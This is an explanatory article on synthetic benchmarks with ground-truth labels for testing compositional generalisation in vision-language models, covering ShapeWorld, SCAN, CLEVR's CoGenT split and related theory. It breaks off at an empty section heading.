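# Synthetic benchmarks with known ground truth for compositional generalisation in language-grounded AI

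## What compositional generalisation is and why researchers build artificial worlds to test it

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle a new combination of parts after learning each part in other combinations. Suppose a neural network is trained on small captioned drawings that include red circles, blue squares and many other coloured shapes, but never a red square. An experimenter then gives it a drawing with the caption "there is a red square", and the network must output whether the caption is true. A person who knows what "red" and "square" mean can do this easily. Networks only sometimes answer correctly, and a correct answer does not show how the network reached it.

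Researchers study this with computer-generated drawings. A program first makes a *scene record*, a list of objects with their shapes, colours and positions, and then produces both the image and the caption from that list. The program can compute whether the caption is true without human judgement, so the label has *ground truth by construction*. Deciding whether a caption is true of an image is called *caption agreement*. It is a small case of *language grounding*, which means tying words to what a system perceives or does, such as "red" to a colour in the picture or "push" to a movement.

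The designer of such a world also decides which pairings occur in training. If the program never draws a red square during training, the red square is a *held-out combination*. An *in-distribution test* uses new drawings of pairings that occurred in training, and an *out-of-distribution test* uses the held-out ones. The difference matters because a network can learn a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right answers in training without the ability being tested. If every square in the training drawings were blue, a network that treated "square" as another word for "blue" would do well on an in-distribution test but fail on red squares.

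### Two abilities that share a name

Papers often use the word "compositional" for two different abilities. The first is telling apart two arrangements of the same parts. A drawing of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a drawing of a blue square and a red circle, but the caption "there is a red square" is true only of the first drawing. This ability requires *binding*, which means keeping track of which attribute or role belongs to which object. The second ability is handling a combination that was absent from training.

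A system can have either without the other. A network might train on every pairing of colour and shape thousands of times and still confuse the two drawings just described. If a drawing holds only one object, a network can also pass the test on a held-out red square without binding, by checking for red anywhere and for a square anywhere. The simplest dataset in *SHAPEWORLD* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) allows this shortcut because each image contains a single shape. Its eight shapes and seven colours make 56 pairings, of which 50 are used in training and six, including the red square, are held out. A second dataset holds out the same pairings but puts several shapes in each image, so binding matters.

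Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, designed a test of compositional generalisation using a dataset called SQOOP. Each image contains five scattered letters and digits, and each question asks whether one named character stands in a spatial relation to another, as in "is there an A left of a B?" Both named characters are always in the image, so a model can't answer by checking whether they are present. For this example, the image would also have some other character to the right of an A and some other character to the left of a B. The test questions pair characters that no training question paired.

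By contrast, Sort-of-CLEVR, a simple set of questions about relations between objects, holds out no combinations from training in its standard form. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to probe relational computation and uses SQOOP to test generalisation.

The distinction has become more important as models have grown. An experimenter who trains a network from scratch in an artificial world knows every combination in its training data, but nobody can list all the combinations in data taken from the web. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, describes such training data as "web-scale and opaque". The web surely contains red squares, for example, so testing a web-trained model on them gives little evidence about how it handles new combinations. A generated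 suite can still show whether the model tells arrangements apart.

### From truth conditions to SCAN

The logician Richard Montague formalised the old idea that a sentence gets its meaning from its parts. In "English as a Formal Language" (1970), he treated English sentences as logical expressions that one can evaluate against a model of the world. For example, "Most squares are green" is true if more than half of the squares are green. Kuhnle and Copestake acknowledge his influence, and their program evaluates captions against the scene record in much the same way.

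In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) turned compositionality into an objection to neural networks. They started from the observation that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. It would not hold if people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, because they could then learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

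Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can form the sentence "John loves the girl" can also form "the girl loves John" because sentences have constituents, and a word contributes roughly the same meaning to each sentence where it occurs. If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, this connection would be unexplained. They made the same argument about thought, even in animals without language. They wrote that it would be odd to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could not learn to choose the picture with the triangle larger than the square. They concluded that mental representations must have parts too. Connectionist networks, as they understood them, linked states by how often they had occurred together and had no such parts. They allowed that, at most, a network might implement a mind that has structured representations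 at a higher level.

This is an argument about the best explanation of a fact about people. It gives a reason to doubt that a network will be systematic by default, but it doesn't prove that no network could learn to behave systematically, so networks still need to be tested. Someone with a phrase book that lists both sentences about John and the girl could produce both, and so could a network trained on both. An experimenter who wants evidence of systematicity therefore has to leave one out of the training data. Natural language complicates this test because it contains idioms. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help with "kicked the bucket", and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves thought it uncertain how compositional natural language is. A designer who writes the grammar of an artificial language can exclude idioms.

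Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested compositional generalisation with SCAN, an artificial language with 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. A network must translate each command into actions, so "jump twice" becomes two jumps. With a random split of the commands, the best recurrent network got 99.8 per cent of the unseen commands right. The best result fell to 1.2 per cent when Lake and Baroni held out every compound command containing "jump", even though the network still trained on "jump" alone and on commands such as "run twice" and "walk twice".

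These scores are out of date, since they come from 2017 networks, but two details still matter to anyone designing a held-out test. When Lake and Baroni repeated the experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", accuracy was about 90 per cent. The action of turning left also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left", so the training data included the action in many contexts even though the word's own compound commands were held out. They also conceded that the "jump" test might give a network too little information, because nothing in training showed that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. When training included 32 compound commands with "jump", the network got 88.4 per cent of the others right. It did generalise, but gradually, with more examples, whereas someone who had grasped the rule would have done so all at once.

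Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was meant to test, and that models that do well on it may do badly on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Loula, Baroni and Lake also criticised SCAN's original splits, proposed others that rearrange only familiar words, and again concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

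### What was wrong with photographs

SCAN contains no images. To study language about images, researchers in the mid-2010s mostly used photographs from the web, with questions or captions that paid workers wrote. The best-known collection was the VQA Dataset (for visual question answering), and models could do surprisingly well on it without the pictures.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that many questions in a visual question-answering dataset could be answered correctly without the image. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41 per cent of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those that began "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87 per cent, because the workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, and people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture when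 there is one. A *text-only baseline*, a model that receives the question but not the image, scored 48 per cent overall, while three models that did receive the image scored between 54 and 60.

Making all answers equally common would not have solved this. If half of all answers are "yes", a model can still learn that questions about clocks get "yes" and questions about standing men get "no". The answer has to be uncertain even when the question is known, which Goyal and colleagues write as P(A|Q) rather than P(A). They therefore asked workers to find, for each question, a second, similar photograph with a different answer. Accuracy fell by six or seven points for all three models that used images. The repair was laborious and incomplete. For 22 per cent of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 they were shown. Such a photograph is hard to find for a question like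 "What color is the banana?"

An ordinary test doesn't expose hidden regularities of this sort because the test photographs share them. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models that learned that plates are usually white and relied on this more than on the plate in the picture. The models' accuracy dropped sharply when the same data were split again so that the common answers differed between training and test.

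*Yin and Yang* (2015) reports that questions about clip-art scenes also have language priors. It used a simple program that took at most the first four words of a question and gave the most common answer. Artificial pictures alone evidently do not remove these priors if people write the questions freely, but they make the priors easier to reduce. The same project had workers edit the clip art until the answer changed, which nobody could do with a photograph.

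Captions had a different weakness. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) pointed out in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* that crowdsourcing platforms pay in a way that rewards speed, so workers write short, syntactically simple descriptions. A collection of two million captions may have a rich vocabulary but contain few sentences whose truth depends on how the words are combined.

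### The Clever Hans argument

Clever Hans was a horse who, in the early twentieth century, appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was reacting to cues his owner gave unknowingly. Kuhnle and Copestake use "Clever Hans effect" to describe researchers crediting a model with human-like reasoning that more careful tests would have ruled out.

They argue that this danger applies to real-world datasets in general, not just to one. Deep networks are useful because they find correlations in raw data that people cannot put into words. But they have millions of parameters, and any real-world dataset covers the space of possible inputs thinly, so there will usually be some unnoticed cue that a network may come to rely on. Kuhnle's talk the next year, *"Unit-testing" deep learning with synthetic data* (2018), collected odd results from other people's experiments. One model answered "very" when asked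 how spherical the white bricks of a building are, and gave the same answer when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

Kuhnle and Copestake drew three principles from this:

1. Do not rely on a single, supposedly representative test set; design test items for the specific ability that a model is meant to have.
2. Let the test data differ from the training data, so that success requires compositional generalisation.
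3. Do at least some experiments with clean data, in which the experimenter controls the relation between image and text.

A generated world makes all of these easy to follow, though the third is more limited than it may look. Clean data make hidden cues less likely, but the generating program may still introduce some of its own.

Kuhnle and Copestake call artificial data "a necessary, though not in itself sufficient benchmark" for genuine language understanding, and few have disputed that it is insufficient. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) warned that a system hand-built with knowledge of their artificial world might do well there and generalise to nothing else. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* similarly cautions that high accuracy on held-out pairs in SQOOP, whose questions cover only simple spatial relations, is evidence about recombination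 but not about compositional reasoning in general.

"Necessary" is the more debatable word, because a network may fail for reasons other than lacking the ability to generalise compositionally. The drawings may be unlike anything it has trained on, or, as with "jump", its training may have given it too little to go on. It seems right that a system which understood "red" and "square" would cope with a red square, but a failure is evidence that the network lacks the ability only once the experimenter has excluded such causes.

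### The suites

Six suites recur in the literature, including the four described here. SHAPES is an early and very small one. It has 15,616 questions about arrangements of coloured shapes, but only 244 of the questions are distinct. CLEVR, by Johnson and colleagues, has 100,000 rendered images of simple solids and nearly a million questions, each with a small program that computes its answer. NLVR pairs synthetic images with sentences that people wrote, so its language is natural but its designers had less control over it. Its successor, NLVR2, uses photographs instead because, according to *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019), the synthetic images had limited what the sentences could express.

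ShapeWorld, by Kuhnle and Copestake, generates data from an experimenter's specification of which shapes, colours and kinds of caption may occur in training and in testing. SQOOP is a set of yes-or-no questions about pairs of letters and digits. In gSCAN, which Ruis and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), an agent must carry out a simple English command in a grid world, and the right actions depend on what the grid contains. Parts of gSCAN were hard at first, but Qiu, Hu and colleagues found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) that a general-purpose Transformer did well on most of its splits.

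The researchers who built these suites hoped they would be relevant to deployed systems. Bahdanau and colleagues consider the ability to reason about all object pairs a key prerequisite for real-world use, because a deployed model will encounter unlikely pairs, such as their example of a violin under a car. The gSCAN paper mentions robustness and human-computer interaction among the possible benefits.

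Both are claims about *construct validity*, or how well a score measures the ability it is named after, and the suite's design establishes neither. For safety, the gap between what the score measures and what matters may be wide. A deployed system meets combinations of instruction, tool and circumstance that no one tried in training, and some of these are dangerous even though each part is harmless. The system may also interpret a new combination correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. A network's success or failure with a red square in a drawing may not predict what such a system will do in these cases.

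## How a suite generates scenes, true captions and false captions

Many small choices in the program that generates an artificial suite affect what a score on that suite can show. ShapeWorld illustrates these choices well because its designers documented nearly every step. Kuhnle and Copestake described the first version in 2017, and Kuhnle's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* (2020), gave a much fuller account of a later version.

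In ShapeWorld, a simulator samples a scene record and draws it, a captioner picks a statement and computes whether it is true of the record, and a realiser puts the statement into English.

### Sampling and drawing the scene

The simulator first picks the number of objects and then adds them one at a time, each with a random shape, colour, position, size, rotation and shade. If a new object collides with an earlier one or with the edge of the image, the simulator rejects it and samples again. In the later version, an experimenter can allow overlap of up to a quarter of a shape, but overlapping shapes of the same colour must differ clearly in shade. The simulator draws the finished record as a small image, 64 by 64 pixels in the 2017 experiments.

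Rotation and pixel noise change the image without changing which captions are true. The simulator keeps producing new scenes, so a network never trains on exactly the same example twice, and memorising images does not help it.

This made-up scene record has seven objects and lists only the attributes needed for the captions below. Positions run from 0 to 1, with x measured from the left edge.

| Object | Shape | Colour | x | y |
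|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | green | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | square | green | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 3 | square | green | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | square | red | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | square | red | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 6 | circle | blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | triangle | green | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Sampling uniformly from eight shapes would rarely produce this scene, because the chance that at least five of seven objects are squares is about one in 2,000. A caption about "most squares" needs several squares, so for such captions the simulator can make a particular shape or colour more likely each time it samples one.

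### Computing whether most squares are green

The captioner first selects a sentence pattern and fills in most of it, including words such as "most" or "three", without using the scene record. At this stage it also selects whether the final caption will be true or false and, if false, which part it will alter. It then uses the record to choose shape and colour words that make the statement true before any alteration.

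This order prevents a bias in which numbers appear with which descriptions. Random scenes often contain one red square but seldom four, and often contain four shapes but seldom only one. If the captioner took its numbers from the scene, small numbers would tend to occur with specific descriptions and large numbers with general ones, and a network could learn that pattern from the captions alone.

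The generator for another dataset, COG, works in the reverse order, writing the sentence first and then building a scene to fit it. According to Kuhnle, this makes the language easier to balance but the scenes more contrived. He preferred to start from the scene, partly because a small vocabulary of coloured shapes leaves less room for bias in the captions than in the images.

Suppose the caption is "Most squares are green". The program treats the words as operations on the list of objects. "Squares" keeps objects 1 to 5, and "green" keeps objects 1 to 3 of those. "Most" then compares the two sets:

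number of green squares ÷ number of squares > 1/2

Three divided by five is 0.6, so the caption is true. If object 3 were red, the fraction would be 0.4 and the caption would be false. It would also be false with two green squares out of four, because the formula requires more than half.

Even when the label is correct, a network may be able to answer correctly without this calculation. In the scene above, four of the seven objects are green, so a network that ignored the word "squares" and checked whether most objects were green would also be right. Adding two more blue circles would make that network answer incorrectly, since most squares would still be green but most objects would not.

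### Cases that are neither true nor false

The record gives exact values for colours and shapes, but spatial relations are less clear-cut. Object 3, for example, is slightly to the left of the circle but far from it vertically, so people might disagree about whether it is "to the left of" the circle. A label that depended on such a small difference in position would be an unfair test of a network.

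Kuhnle therefore gave captions a third truth value, *ambiguous*, and the program discards any caption-image pair that receives it. One object counts as left of another only if the horizontal distance between them exceeds both the vertical distance and a minimum. The statement counts as false only if the object is clearly to the right. Object 3 is 0.10 to the left of the circle but 0.35 away from it vertically, so it meets neither the condition for true nor the one for false.

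Longer captions can also take the third value. One example is "Most squares are to the left of a circle". Objects 1 and 2 are clearly to the left of the only circle, objects 4 and 5 are clearly to the right, and object 3 is undecided. If object 3 counts as left, three of the five squares are to the left and the caption is true. If it doesn't, only two are and the caption is false. The program therefore discards the pair.

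The program represents true, ambiguous and false as 1, 0 and −1. When a caption joins two statements with "and", it gets the lower of their values, so the caption is false if one statement is ambiguous and the other is false, but ambiguous if the other is true.

Kuhnle (2018), in *Synthetic data for Visual Question Answering*, already listed the three values among ShapeWorld's main design choices. He chose margins wide enough to exclude most arguable cases, rather than setting the boundaries by asking people when they begin to hesitate. For example, "bigger" applies only to two objects of the same shape, because people can misjudge relative size when the shapes differ. Excluding arguable cases makes the labels more reliable, but even a perfect score is then no evidence of how a network handles borderline cases.

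### Turning a meaning into a sentence

The realiser turns the captioner's logical structure into English. It uses *Dependency Minimal Recursion Semantics* (DMRS), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. For "A square is red", the graph has nodes for "a", "square" and "red". One link marks the square as the thing that is red, and another connects "a" to "square".

A lookup table gives a graph fragment for each part of the caption, and the program joins the fragments. Software then produces the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar whose rules linguists wrote by hand. The grammar handles details that the logic leaves out, such as verb agreement ("squares are" but "square is"). A few rewriting rules make the result sound more natural, for example by changing "A square is a red shape" to "A square is red".

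Unlike a fixed list of sentences, the captions are built from parts that combine freely. Once the designer writes one fragment for a new shape, the shape can occur in every kind of caption. Kuhnle also produced simple captions in Chinese by adding a Chinese grammar and a new lookup table. The program can also turn an English sentence back into logic and compute whether it is true of a scene, so an experimenter can check captions that a model has written.

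Some captions still sound odd, such as the thesis's example "A circle is a yellow circle". The program accepts such redundant captions because their truth depends on the image. By default it rejects "A square is a square", which is always true, and "A square is a red circle", which is always false, because a model could judge either one without the image.

### Two ways to make a false case

Caption agreement also needs pairs in which the caption is false. Kuhnle and Copestake describe two ways to make such a pair. The program can keep the caption and sample a second scene, or keep the scene and alter the caption. Either way, it must check the caption against the scene again, because the caption may be true by accident.

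A general caption is often true of a second scene by accident. Suppose the caption is "There is a blue shape" and the new scene has six shapes, each with one of seven equally likely colours. The chance that at least one is blue is 1 − (6/7)⁶, or about 60 per cent. For "There is a blue circle", if each shape is also one of eight equally likely types, the chance is about 10 per cent. Without a check, many pairs meant to be false would be mislabelled.

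Altering the caption carries the same risk. If a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and the program randomly changes both words in the true caption "There is a red square", it may produce "There is a blue circle", which is also true. Changing only one word can also leave the caption true. In the seven-object scene, "There is a red square" and "There is a green square" are both true.

Whether an alteration is sure to make a true caption false depends on the caption's meaning. In "Most squares are green", changing "green" to another colour always makes the caption false, because only one colour can apply to more than half of the squares. Changing "squares" to "triangles" leaves it true, because the only triangle is green. Evaluating every altered caption against the record is simpler than working out a rule for each pattern.

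The two methods also differ in how hard their false captions are to detect. A second scene usually differs from the first in many ways, so a model can often reject the pair from a crude comparison. If the caption mentions a square and the new scene contains none, the model can reject the pair without using colour. The later version of ShapeWorld therefore usually alters a single detail of a true caption to produce a *foil*, a false caption that differs from the true one as little as possible.

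Only some false captions test binding, which is the ability to match each attribute to the right object. In a scene with a red square and a blue circle, a model can reject "There is a yellow square" because nothing is yellow. To reject "There is a red circle", it must recognise that the red object is not the circle, since the scene contains both something red and something circular. Kuhnle and Copestake reported results separately for false captions built from random attributes and for those built from attributes already in the scene, so that an average would not hide the difference.

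*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models with similar foils. For an image of a yellow cube and a cyan cone, the choices in the hardest setting include the true label "yellow cube" and the swapped labels "yellow cone" and "cyan cube". For spatial relations, the foils for "cube left sphere" either change the relation ("cube right sphere") or swap the objects ("sphere left cube"). Making both changes would give "sphere right cube", which is true again.

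False captions can still cause problems after the truth of each pair has been checked. For example, altered captions may follow slightly different word patterns from true ones, and a text-only baseline could exploit the difference.

### Holding out pairs and object counts

The 2017 version of ShapeWorld has eight shapes (square, rectangle, triangle, pentagon, cross, circle, semicircle and ellipse) and seven colours (red, green, blue, yellow, magenta, cyan and white). Kuhnle and Copestake divided the 56 pairs as follows:

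| Use | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Training | the other 50 |
| Validation | red square, green triangle, blue circle |
| Test | yellow rectangle, cyan ellipse, magenta cross |

Researchers use validation data to compare versions of a model during development. They need separate pairs for testing because a researcher who has repeatedly adjusted a network to do well on red squares can no longer use red squares as a fresh test.

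No shape or colour occurs in more than one of the six held-out pairs. A network therefore trains on squares in six other colours and on seven other red shapes, but never on a red square. This makes the test fairly generous, because a failure on red squares is unlikely to come from too little experience of red things or of squares.

A designer who holds out a pair such as "red square" has to keep it out of the training captions as well as the training scenes. If the simulator never draws a red square in training but the captioner still writes "There is a red square" as a false caption, that caption is false every time it appears. The network could learn to reject the words "red square" and would then fail on the held-out pair for that reason.

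Kuhnle and Copestake held out numbers of objects in the same way. In the dataset with several shapes per image, training scenes have one, two, three or five objects, validation scenes have four and test scenes have six. In the dataset about quantities, training scenes have three, four, five or seven objects, validation scenes have six and test scenes have eight. In both datasets, the validation number falls between numbers used in training, while the test number is larger than any of them, which may well make the test scenes harder.

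In the dataset with several shapes, the held-out pairs and the held-out counts change together, so a lower score could come from the new pairs, the more crowded image or both. To find out which, an experimenter must generate extra tests that change one thing at a time, which is easy with a configurable simulator.

Researchers still use the same basic design. For instance, *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (2026) uses a benchmark of images and captions whose training set contains every shape and relation but only some of their combinations.

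### CLEVR's programs and the CoGenT split

CLEVR scenes contain three to ten solid objects, each a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Johnson and colleagues sample a record for each scene and render it with Blender, a 3D graphics software package. They answer each question with a *functional program*, a chain of simple operations on the record.

For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the program works like this:

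1. Take all the objects and keep the cylinders.
2. Check that there is exactly one cylinder.
3. Find everything behind it.
4. Keep the cubes.
5. Check that there is exactly one cube, and return its colour.

If either check fails, the question has no single answer, so the generator rejects it as ill-posed. It also rejects questions with needless parts. For example, if a scene contains only one cube, there's no need to mention the sphere in "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?"

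Johnson and colleagues generated their questions from templates. They defined 90 question families, each with one program pattern and an average of four sentence patterns. They wrote one or two sentence patterns per family by hand and paid crowdworkers to rephrase them. This gives the questions more natural variety than ShapeWorld's captions have, but each new kind of question needs a new family. Kuhnle argues that templates make even small points of grammar hard to get right, such as choosing between "a" and "an".

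CLEVR uses questions with known answers, so it does not need false captions. To make guessing harder, its generator rejects some questions so that the answers within each question family are about equally common.

A correct answer may require less reasoning than the question suggests. For example, a scene might contain two brown cubes, only one of which is behind the cylinder. The question "What colour is the cube behind the cylinder?" is well-formed because the cylinder is needed to pick out the cube, but the answer is "brown" for either cube. Johnson and colleagues measured this by removing steps from each question's program until the answer changed. Models' errors increased with the length of the shortened program but not with the length of the original.

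For compositional generalisation they made a separate version of CLEVR, known as CoGenT. Its two conditions differ only in which colours the cubes and cylinders may have:

| Shape | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | grey, blue, brown or yellow | red, green, purple or cyan |
| Cylinder | red, green, purple or cyan | grey, blue, brown or yellow |
| Sphere | any of the eight colours | any of the eight colours |

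The model is trained in Condition A and tested in both conditions. Three shapes and eight colours make 24 shape-colour pairs. Condition A leaves out eight of these, or a third, compared with about a ninth in ShapeWorld.

CoGenT also gives a network a much stronger reason to link shape with colour. In Condition A, a network that recognises a cube can rule out half of the colours without looking at the cube's surface, but this shortcut gives wrong answers in Condition B. In ShapeWorld, knowing that a training object is a square rules out only red. CoGenT therefore tests whether a network can avoid or overcome a strong misleading regularity, while ShapeWorld's split tests whether it can handle the few shape-colour combinations missing from training.

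The spheres serve as a control because they have the same colours in both conditions. If a network does worse on cubes and cylinders in Condition B but equally well on spheres, the new pairings are the likely cause. Johnson and colleagues found this pattern when they tested models on questions about colour.

### What people still decide

In both suites the program computes the labels using word meanings that people chose. ShapeWorld defines "round" to include circles, ellipses and semicircles, though not everyone would call a semicircle round. The record lists "square" and "rectangle" as different shapes, so "There is a rectangle" is false of a drawing that contains only a square, even though every square is a rectangle in geometry. In the 2017 dataset "two" means at least two, so "Two blue shapes are pentagons" is true when three blue shapes are pentagons, but many people would take it to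 mean exactly two.

Some sentences have more than one reading. "All squares are above a circle" could mean that one circle is below every square, or that each square has some circle below it. Under ShapeWorld's definitions, the caption is true if the second reading holds. A network that consistently applied the first reading would be marked wrong on some captions, but only because the designers chose the second.

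A label can also match the record even if the image doesn't show what the record contains, for example because an object is too small or partly hidden. Kuhnle and Copestake checked for this by training a network to name shapes and colours from the images alone, and it was right about 98 per cent of the time. The risk is greater if an image-generating model makes the pictures, since it may not draw what the record lists.

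CLEVR's computed labels for "behind" can differ from human judgement. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the everyday meaning depends on viewpoint and context and that they could not easily reproduce it, so they used a simple definition. The program projects the camera's line of sight onto the ground and counts one object as behind another if it is further along that direction, however small the difference.

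Pearson and colleagues built their benchmark with CLEVR's image generator, adding cones. They left out "front" and "behind" because even people often struggle to tell which of two shapes is further forward. They could instead have required a minimum difference in depth, as ShapeWorld does for "left". Omitting the two words avoids labels that people would dispute, but it limits their relational test to "left" and "right".

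## Theory: what a held-out combination can show

The colours and shapes in a suite form a grid of pairs. The designer holds some pairs out of training but keeps every colour and every shape in it. The learner must then extend what it has learned to the missing pairs.

Two conditions on the split between training and test data matter. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, define the task as one where no combination occurs in both training and testing. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, require that every part in the test has occurred in training. If the training images contained nothing red, a test on red squares would measure extrapolation to a new colour rather than the ability to recombine known parts.

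### Why the training data do not settle the answer

In Condition A of CoGenT, cubes and cylinders have no colours in common, while spheres can have any colour. Suppose a network must name an object's shape and learns this rule:

- If the object is a sphere, answer "sphere".
- Otherwise, answer "cube" if it is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and "cylinder" if it is red, green, purple or cyan.

The rule labels the shape of every object correctly in Condition A. In Condition B, the cubes and cylinders swap colours, so the rule labels every cube a cylinder and every cylinder a cube. It still labels spheres correctly, so its accuracy is one third if the three shapes are equally common answers.

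Random guessing also scores one third on average, so the overall score cannot distinguish a network that learned the colour rule from one that learned nothing. Separate scores for each shape reveal the difference, because the colour rule gets all the spheres right and none of the cubes or cylinders, while guessing gets about a third of each right.

The colour rule is one of many that fit the training data. Condition A contains 16 of the 24 pairs, and a rule could give any of three answers for each of the other eight. That makes 3⁸ = 6,561 rules, of which only one gives the right answer for every held-out pair. More images of the same 16 pairs would not reduce the number of rules. Adding red cubes to the training data would cut it to 3⁷ = 2,187. The network would then have to tell red cubes from red cylinders by shape, but it could still use colour for the rest.

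Something other than the training data must therefore lead the learner to one rule. This *inductive bias* may come from the network's architecture, the training procedure or earlier training on other data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, point out that networks tend to favour simple features that happen to correlate with the answer over more complex ones that would generalise. Colour is plausibly the simpler feature here, since a small patch of surface is enough to identify it.

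A held-out test thus measures a learner's bias as well as its ability. A network that can represent the shape rule might still fail in Condition B because training led it to the colour rule. A low score is much stronger evidence about what this network learned from these pairs than about what networks of its kind can learn.

### When a missing pair can be calculated

The situation changes if the learner can assume something about how colour and shape combine. Suppose each object has a price, which is a charge for its colour plus a charge for its shape. The learner knows that prices work this way but does not know the charges. It sees four prices in a miniature version of Condition A:

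| | Cube | Cylinder | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 3 | not seen | 4 |
| Red | not seen | 10 | 7 |

The two spheres differ only in colour, so red must cost 3 more than grey. A red cube therefore costs 3 + 3 = 6, and a grey cylinder costs 10 − 3 = 7. The learner can calculate both prices without knowing any single charge.

Without the spheres, the learner's only data are that a grey cube costs 3 and a red cylinder costs 10. If the charges are 1 for grey, 2 for a cube, 4 for red and 6 for a cylinder, a red cube costs 6. If they are 0 for grey and 3 for a cube, with the other two unchanged, a red cube costs 7. Both sets of charges fit these data, which determine that the prices of a red cube and a grey cylinder add up to 13, but not what each one is.

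The general rule is easiest to see as a drawing with a dot for each colour and each shape, and a line for each pair seen in training. The seen pairs determine a missing value exactly when a path of lines connects its colour to its shape. For the red cube, the path runs from red to sphere to grey to cube, and the learner alternately adds and subtracts the values along it:

red sphere − grey sphere + grey cube = 7 − 4 + 3 = 6

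If there is no path, the missing value could be anything. Without the spheres, for example, red connects only to cylinder. Adding any amount to the charge for red and subtracting it from the charge for a cylinder leaves the price of a red cylinder unchanged but changes the price of a red cube.

In the full CoGenT, the spheres link all eight colours, so an additive learner could calculate all eight missing pairs. Without spheres, the grid would split into two groups, cubes with their four colours and cylinders with theirs, and the learner could calculate none of the missing pairs. Adding red cubes would join the two groups and determine the other seven pairs. ShapeWorld's split does not have this problem, because training includes red circles, green circles and green squares, which together connect red to square.

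The same training pairs leave 6,561 rules open in the first argument and determine every missing value in the second. This is because the first argument allows any table of answers, while the second allows only tables in which changing grey to red makes the same difference for every shape. The training pairs don't supply that restriction, so the learner has to assume it, and the assumption helps only if it is true. If the shop charged extra for red cubes in particular, the learner would calculate the wrong price, and nothing in its training data would reveal the mistake.

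The calculation also needs exact values, but a classifier usually trains only on labels. Suppose a network scores each answer by adding a colour term and a shape term, then picks the answer with the highest score. "Sphere" scores 2 for any sphere and 0 for anything else. "Cube" scores 1 for the four colours that cubes have in training, and "cylinder" scores 1 for the other four. Every score is additive, but the network follows the colour rule, so it fits the training labels perfectly and fails on every held-out pair.

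In *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, Akyürek and Andreas (2022) fill the gap with a different assumption, that words of the same type play the same role. They prove that, under this assumption, swapping two such words throughout a correct example, together with whatever corresponds to them in the image, gives another correct example. If the words are "grey" and "red", a training scene with a grey cube becomes one with a red cube, which breaks the colour rule. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised one network's accuracy in Condition B from 73 to 86 per cent. However, the method has to identify which parts of an image correspond to "grey", and it can't separate colour from texture if its code for the image combines them.

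### A theorem about rendering

Wiedemer and colleagues prove a result like the price example for images. They treat an image as the product of two steps. A component function φ renders each object from its description z, which lists properties such as position, shape and colour. A composition function C then merges the results:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

If merging is simple addition, a change to one object alters the image in the same way whatever the other objects are. Training images that cover every description of each object then determine each component function up to a constant. The theorem extends this to other ways of merging, under these assumptions:

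- The model and the world use the same composition function, and all the functions are smooth enough to differentiate.
- Every part in the test also occurs in training.
- The training data vary enough to reveal each component fully. If one object can hide another, for example, every pixel of the hidden object must be visible in at least one training image.
- The model's components match the true ones at one starting point, which fixes the constant.

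A model that fits the training data perfectly will then also fit every new combination.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with images of two small shapes, at least one of which was always in a standard state during training. They scored networks on how well they drew the images from the descriptions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of combination but −0.50 over the whole range. A network with a separate component for each shape and a built-in rule for layering them scored 0.96 on familiar kinds and 0.95 over the whole range. Its score over the whole range fell to 0.59 when parts of the background shape were hidden in every training image. Another version violated the condition on training variety and still generalised well, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

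The theorem's main limitation for the suites in this field is that it covers drawing an image from a known scene record, whereas a network doing caption agreement starts from the image and has to infer what it contains. The theorem also assumes that the composition function is known, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in language a model would have to learn it.

Combinations are harder to generate when their parts interact. According to *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a model can produce a peacock eating rice only if it has already learned the relevant interaction from another example, such as a chicken eating rice. The fewer factors each piece of the image depends on, the more likely training has covered the required combination of them. If a piece depended on both the exact colour and the exact shape, the model would need to have seen that pair in training.

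### Whether networks become additive

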